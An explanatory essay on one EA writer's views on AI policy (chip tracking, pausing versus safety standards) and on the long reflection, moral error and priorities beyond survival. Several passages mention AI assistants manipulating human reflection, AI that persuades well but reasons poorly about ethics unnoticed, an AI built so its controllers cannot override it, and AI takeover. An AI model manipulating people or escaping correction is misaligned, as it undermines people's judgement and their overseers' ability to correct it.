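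On LessWrong, a reader asked Aldred why participants thought that tracking chips through firmware, the low-level software built into them, was only half as likely as limits on computing power. Posting as _will_, he agreed that the two policies would need similar political will. One forecaster had told him that it was 90% likely to be physically possible, and 70% likely to be logistically possible, to update 95% of the chips covered by the 2022 US export controls before 2028. Aldred therefore multiplied the 15% chance of computing limits by both figures:

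0.15 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 9%

The reported forecast was 7%, and Aldred took the gap between this and his own result to mean that the other forecasters thought the technical side a little harder. A 7% forecast implies a 47% chance of overcoming the technical obstacles, compared with 63% in his calculation. But if the forecaster's 70% already allowed for the updates being physically impossible, the 90% shouldn't be included, and the result is 10.5%. The calculation also assumes that any government that would limit computing power would also want usage tracking. It is a reasonable check that the forecast was not wildly off, but it shows little more than that. Aldred was surprised by how high the two technical figures were and had no time to ask about them.

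The nearest thing to this policy now is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In November 2026 negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the government choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical checks such as periodic audits, and give it up to a year to impose them. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account supports the forecaster who was optimistic about the technology, but it doesn't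 make the forecast much more likely to come true, because the workshop's question was about how people use chips and the bill is about where the chips are.

### Paying for safety or slowing down

In September 2023, during a week-long EA Forum debate about pausing AI, Aldred noticed that two groups trying to reduce the same risk seemed to have different plans. The policy people he knew in or near government talked about making every big lab accept the "alignment tax", the extra time, money and effort needed to make a system safe. They mainly feared that one lab would skimp on safety to get ahead, and those in the United States also wanted to keep China from ever taking the lead. Technical researchers, and policy researchers at organisations linked to effective altruism, doubted that any feasible amount of safety work would produce a safe AGI on the current path. They wanted governments to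 coordinate to slow or stop development while researchers worked out what to do.

Aldred admits that he had talked to only about five policy people, and he asked readers whether he was mistaken. Officials tend to propose what a government might accept, so their proposals are weak evidence of how much safety work they privately think would be enough. Some of his contacts may have shared the researchers' doubts but seen no point in asking for a global halt in 2023.

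The two plans don't have to conflict either. To make labs pay for safety or to enforce a halt, a government would need inspectors with access to the labs and the legal power to act on what they find. The danger is that politicians pass a modest safety law and think they have dealt with the problem.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They say that society may need the option of buying time, but they don't ask anyone to use it.

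Two months later, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside each lab, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress across democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Researchers learn a great deal from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

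Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This is still the policy people's plan from 2023, except that labs would also have to slow down. One of his reasons for opposing a pause is that he thinks AI can be built safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The researchers Aldred described doubted that AI could be built safely, at least with any level of effort that labs were likely to make.

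People outside the labs disagree about who should slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a legally required pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

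Aldred's position is closer to the researchers'. In a 2024 LessWrong comment, posting as _will_, he basically agrees with a plan he quotes from Zach Stein-Perlman. Under this plan, developers would first build AI systems that can do everything humans can and that we can trust enough to defer to, which might take five to ten years after AGI. Meanwhile, the US government would stop anyone from building anything wildly more intelligent.

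That is several times the delay Amodei hopes for. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, or Chinese projects will overtake them. His plan therefore can't delay AI by more than that lead, even if alignment needs longer. A delay of five to ten years would almost certainly require China's agreement, but by November 2026 the progress Amodei could welcome was a hotline for reporting AI incidents and some encouragement of further cooperation.

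## The long reflection and the risk of moral error

Five to ten years of delay would give people time to build AI systems they could trust. They would still have to decide what to do with the future those systems made possible, and *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) collects writing on how to decide well. In the long reflection, humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies or fixing the values of its most powerful AI. Aldred opens the list by saying he thinks this area is more important than ordinary AI safety, significantly more neglected and about as tractable (meaning that extra work on it achieves about as much), so it may be the highest priority in effective altruism.

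He took up the subject after the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in early 2024 that people were excited about such work but little of it had reached the Forum.

Early writers on the long reflection mentioned 10,000 years or more. In a LessWrong comment, _will_ takes MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord to mean that thousands of years would be worth spending if the answer took that long to find, not that it would take that long. The universe will stay habitable for far longer, so the delay would do little harm compared with a permanent mistake. According to a footnote in the list, some people now take seriously the idea of a reflection lasting only weeks, because fast AI systems would do most of the thinking. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, doubts that the long reflection would be a separate period, since new questions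 might keep coming up for as long as civilisation lasts.

Aldred's introductory readings include critical posts by the economist Robin Hanson ("'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea") and a Forum user named Larks ("The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation"). One obvious worry is that keeping everyone from doing anything irreversible for centuries would require enormous power over them, and a world under that much control might stop improving in other ways too. If the reflection takes weeks, stagnation hardly matters, but somebody still has to hold everyone else back, and people would have little time to notice if the AI systems doing the thinking had gone wrong.

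### How a reflection could fail

Much of the list is about reflection going wrong even after humanity has agreed to it. The people doing the reflecting may be malevolent or fanatical, or may care more about status than about being right. Other people or AI systems could also manipulate them. In a comment under the list, Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts on the foundations of ethics, describes some ways reflection could fail. A search for arguments that persuade people might turn up ones that exploit quirks of the human mind. Someone who asks an AI assistant to simulate different pleasures for comparison might spend centuries in the simulations and forget why they started. Even an assistant that tries to be neutral has to choose its words, and the order in which it presents ideas could affect the conclusion.

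If AI systems do most of the thinking, they also have to be good at philosophy. Aldred gives this problem its own set of readings, nearly all by Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer. Developers can check whether an AI's program runs or its proof is valid, but they have no set of correct answers for checking its ethics. So an AI might become excellent at engineering and persuasion but remain poor at philosophy, and people might not be able to tell. Aldred was still worried about this in 2025. He had asked another LessWrong user whether AI that does what its developers intend would also be good at philosophy.

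Gloor mainly objects to leaving moral questions to a later reflection. Somebody has to design the reflection, and doing so already involves moral judgement. A person who thinks alone for years may grow lonely and strange, but companions will influence the result. In a comfortable retreat where nobody is suffering, people may lose the sense of urgency that made them care about ethics. Gloor thinks there are probably no objective moral facts for the process to discover, so small changes in the set-up could lead the same person to different values, or to none that feel final. He concludes that people may reasonably settle some of their moral views now, although he sees good reasons to wait, such as being unsure how to reason about ethics.

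If the result of a long reflection depends heavily on its design, the design matters more, and Aldred's list is largely about design. This dependence therefore weakens the case for a long reflection less than it might seem to, but it does count against treating whatever comes out as the right answer. Gloor had made a related point in September 2023, replying to Aldred's repost of an old warning from Wei Dai that movements need moral uncertainty to keep them from becoming fanatical. Gloor said that someone restrained only by uncertainty is dangerous, because people sometimes become more certain.

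#### Promises to share power

A reflection that includes everyone also requires whoever builds superintelligence first to let the others take part. Suppose the United States expects to win the race and promises to share power and respect other countries' sovereignty. It might promise this out of fairness, or to give its rivals less reason to race and cut corners on safety. But once it has superintelligence, nobody can make it keep the promise, so its rivals have little reason to believe the promise beforehand. Aldred found no work on this exact problem.

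One place he suggests looking is the windfall clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. Another is to build the promise into the leading AI model itself and let other countries inspect it, since people can't show each other their own source code but developers could perhaps show an AI's. Aldred recognizes that the promise is credible only if the people who control the AI can't override it, while safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI that has gone wrong. He concedes that this conflict may rule the idea out. The other countries would also need to know that the model they had inspected was the one in use.

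Aldred points to the US Constitution, the United Nations and treaties on nuclear weapons and the environment for lessons on building institutions. He wants case studies of how they came about and how long they took, so that people know when to start work. Wei Dai commented that the list should include failed attempts to build or reform institutions. He is right, because all of Aldred's examples were successfully created, and a reader who studies only those will overestimate the chances of creating another.

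Wei Dai also asked why the list doesn't consider pausing AI development and reflecting before anyone builds AGI. Humanity could then choose to resume development or do something else, such as subsidising embryo selection for higher intelligence so that more people could take part in the decision. He doubts that most people could fully understand many of the list's topics, even with an AI's help. Pausing first would avoid relying on AI philosophers whom nobody can check, but governments have not agreed to a pause, and embryo selection would take a generation or more because the children would have to grow up.

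Aldred says his *Long Reflection Reading List* will bring readers to the frontier of public knowledge. A commenter called this misleading, because philosophers have written thousands of papers on whether there are moral truths, while Aldred's readings on that question are podcasts and posts by people in or near effective altruism. Aldred does note that there is a large literature beyond his selection, and he explains elsewhere in the list that he prefers texts that show why a topic matters for decisions. Choosing texts this way is sensible for an introduction, but it won't take readers to the frontier of moral philosophy.

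### Moral error

A year after the list, MacAskill gave the name "moral error" to the outcome that a good reflection is supposed to prevent. The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* lists his post "Moral error as an existential risk", dated 17 March 2025. The post was an unfinished draft for *Better Futures*, a series he published that August (MacAskill, 2025). By moral error he means an outcome in which most future beings endorse their civilisation, although it has lost an enormous amount of value because they want the wrong things. Nobody needs to be miserable in such a world, which could be much better than today's and still be only a small fraction as good as it might have been.

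One of his examples is a future full of "happiness machines", digital beings that feel constant bliss but have no independence and never grow. This may be close to the best possible use of the universe's resources if only conscious experience matters, but it is nearly a total waste if a good life also requires knowledge, friendship or achievement. Today the two views mostly recommend the same things, such as better health and less poverty, so humanity has never had to choose between them.

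Voting rights for digital beings are another example. If digital beings have moral status, denying them political rights may create a huge number of second-class citizens. But if they get the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and control society, and anything valuable that depends on distinctively human preferences could disappear. People have often won rights by demanding them, but a company that wants cheap digital workers can design them to approve of their situation, however bad it is. They would then not complain, and victims' complaints are the usual evidence of injustice.

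MacAskill says that someone who rejects objective moral facts can still worry about moral error, by asking what they would want after ideal reflection. One commenter agreed but thought the danger greater if there are objective facts, since even a superintelligence might struggle to find them. For illustration, the commenter suggested that a century of reflection might be 90% likely to avoid massive error by people's own standards, but only 40% likely if that required finding an objective truth.

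A different commenter objected that many of these errors are mistakes about facts, and that philosophers trained in ethics may find it convenient to call them moral. The draft gives a purely factual example, a civilisation that never settles other stars because it wrongly believes it can't. Whether a digital being feels anything is also at least partly a factual question. But even people who knew exactly what the happiness machines felt could disagree about whether bliss is enough, and no further measurement would resolve that. The objection is still a good reason to work on how societies form beliefs as well as values.

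MacAskill also thinks a civilisation could lose most of its potential value by following the wrong theory of rational choice. Aldred and the researcher Chi Nguyen, who posts as Chi, have written about one dispute over such theories. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) starts with a game between a person and an exact copy of that person. Each can take $1 or give the other $2, without seeing what the other does. Taking the dollar pays more whatever the copy does, but the copy will make the same choice, so each gets $2 if they give and $1 if they take. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this reasoning to distant agents who think somewhat as we do, in a universe that may be infinite. Helping their values is evidence that they are helping ours, even though neither side can ever affect the other. In a model with a million agents, each creates either $1 for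 its own values or $3 to be split among everyone's. If an agent's choice is tied half as strongly to the choices of agents with other values as to those of like-minded ones, sharing is worth about $30 to its own values and keeping about $21. If it is tied less than about a third as strongly, keeping is worth more. Chi and Aldred call the true ratio highly contested, and many philosophers reject the reasoning even for exact copies. If the reasoning is sound, developers should build AGI that is cooperative towards other value systems.

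### Is this more important than AI safety?

Aldred supports his claim about importance with a footnote, which he calls a crude simplification of a model he had no time to write up. He assigns extinction a value of 0, a middling future 1 and a great future 100. Replacing extinction with a middling future therefore gains 1, while replacing a middling future with a great one gains 99, or 99 times as much.

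The comparison depends almost entirely on the value assigned to a middling future. If that value is 50, the two gains are equal, and if it is 90, avoiding extinction is worth nine times as much. *Better Futures* explains such numbers using gambles. For example, someone who values a great future at 100 times a middling one should prefer a 2% chance of a great future and a 98% chance of extinction to a guaranteed middling future.

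MacAskill is uneasy about gambles like this. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), he imagined a happy, peaceful society that stays in our solar system until the Sun swells up in five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to size, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. He finds that hard to believe, and would hesitate to give up such a society for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size. But he also sees serious problems with views on which extra size adds less and less value, and he has no theory he is happy with. The 1% in Aldred's footnote is therefore an assumption about an unsolved problem in ethics.

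#### What the footnote leaves out

If humanity avoids extinction, it may go on to build a great future rather than a middling one. If it has a 10% chance of a great future (worth 100) and otherwise ends up with a middling one (worth 1), survival is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, not 1.

A better future also matters only if humanity survives to see it, and Aldred's 60% chance of doom leaves a 40% chance of survival. An extra percentage point on the survivors' chance of a great future then adds 0.01 × 0.4 × 99, or about 0.40. An extra point on the chance of survival adds 0.01 × 10.9, or about 0.11. The first gain, which supports Aldred's side, is still larger, but by a factor of less than four instead of 99. It becomes the smaller of the two if survivors have more than about a 39% chance of a great future. This assumes that a percentage point is equally hard to gain in either case, which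 nobody knows.

He gave the 60% figure when he announced Metaculus's week of questions about the world after AGI. The questions assumed that humans had not gone extinct, and participants forecast, among other things, how many people would live in poverty and whether a long reflection would be under way. Aldred complained that the leaders of AI companies talked freely about scientific advances but seemed deliberately vague about how much power their companies would have. He also warned that people who forecast short-term events well may be less suited to questions like these, and asked participants to explain their reasoning. It is consistent for him to expect doom and still want people to plan now for what would follow survival. But the case for working on survival gets stronger as doom becomes more likely, and his footnote doesn't account for that.

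Extinction might also be worth more than 0, because aliens could settle the space that humanity left empty. Aldred guesses that they would make it about 30% as valuable by our values as humanity would, but stresses that he is very unsure. MacAskill thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. Together, these guesses make extinction worth about 15% of an average human future. In the example above, that is 1.6, so leaving space to aliens would be better than a middling human future. This hardly lowers the value of AI safety, though, because an AI that took over and spread through space would hinder aliens too.

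The footnote has no outcome worse than extinction either. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes MacAskill's work for the same omission, pointing out that humanity could fill the universe with suffering wild animals or mistreated digital beings. If such futures are likely enough, survival is worth much less than 10.9, and preventing the worst outcomes may matter more than reaching the best.

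#### MacAskill's version

*Better Futures* makes a similar case with explicit probabilities. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that survivors can expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the survivors' future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. With Aldred's 40% chance of survival, the gains are 6% and 36%, so the second is six times the first.

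Aldred and MacAskill agree about the direction on importance, but their agreement isn't independent support, since MacAskill's writing prompted the list. They differ on tractability. Aldred says, without giving an argument, that it is roughly the same as for AI safety. MacAskill estimates that work on better futures is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, which roughly cancels his estimate that it is 10 to 100 times more neglected. In the symposium five months earlier, MacAskill had said that the greater neglectedness outweighs the lower tractability.

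He puts the difference in importance at about 100 times, so his figures make work on better futures roughly 100 times as pressing overall. Yet he concludes only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in priority. He seems to distrust the result of multiplying his estimates, and he is least sure of the one for tractability. People already want to stay alive, which helps campaigns against extinction, whereas hardly anyone cares how humanity uses distant galaxies. Some improvements, such as rights for AI systems, may go against the interests of people alive now.

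Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, raised another difficulty in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo a change in values, so today's efforts to improve values may not last unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, partly because AGI could enforce a regime's rules indefinitely. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill and Assadi have since argued at greater length, in *Beyond existential risk* (2026), that people can shape how values, institutions and power become locked in.

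Wei Dai called the neglect of these problems one of the most important puzzles of our time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered several explanations under Aldred's list. Many people think radical change from AI is far off or will never come, and others accept that it may be near but treat it as remote. Academics seldom change fields in response to events. Altruists often conclude that future people or AI systems can handle these questions, and there are no projects ready for newcomers to join. If the neglect comes from academics being slow to change fields or people treating AI as remote, that suggests an opportunity others have missed. But if people stay away because AI will do the work better later, or because nothing useful can be done yet, then the neglect is partly a sign that the problems are hard to make progress on now, and Aldred shouldn't count it fully in the area's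 favour.

MacAskill's best evidence to the contrary is AI safety. Ten years ago he was very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, but years of research and new organisations turned it into a field with plenty to work on and fund. He accepts that this took a long time, and that work on better futures looks more worthwhile if AGI is at least three years away.
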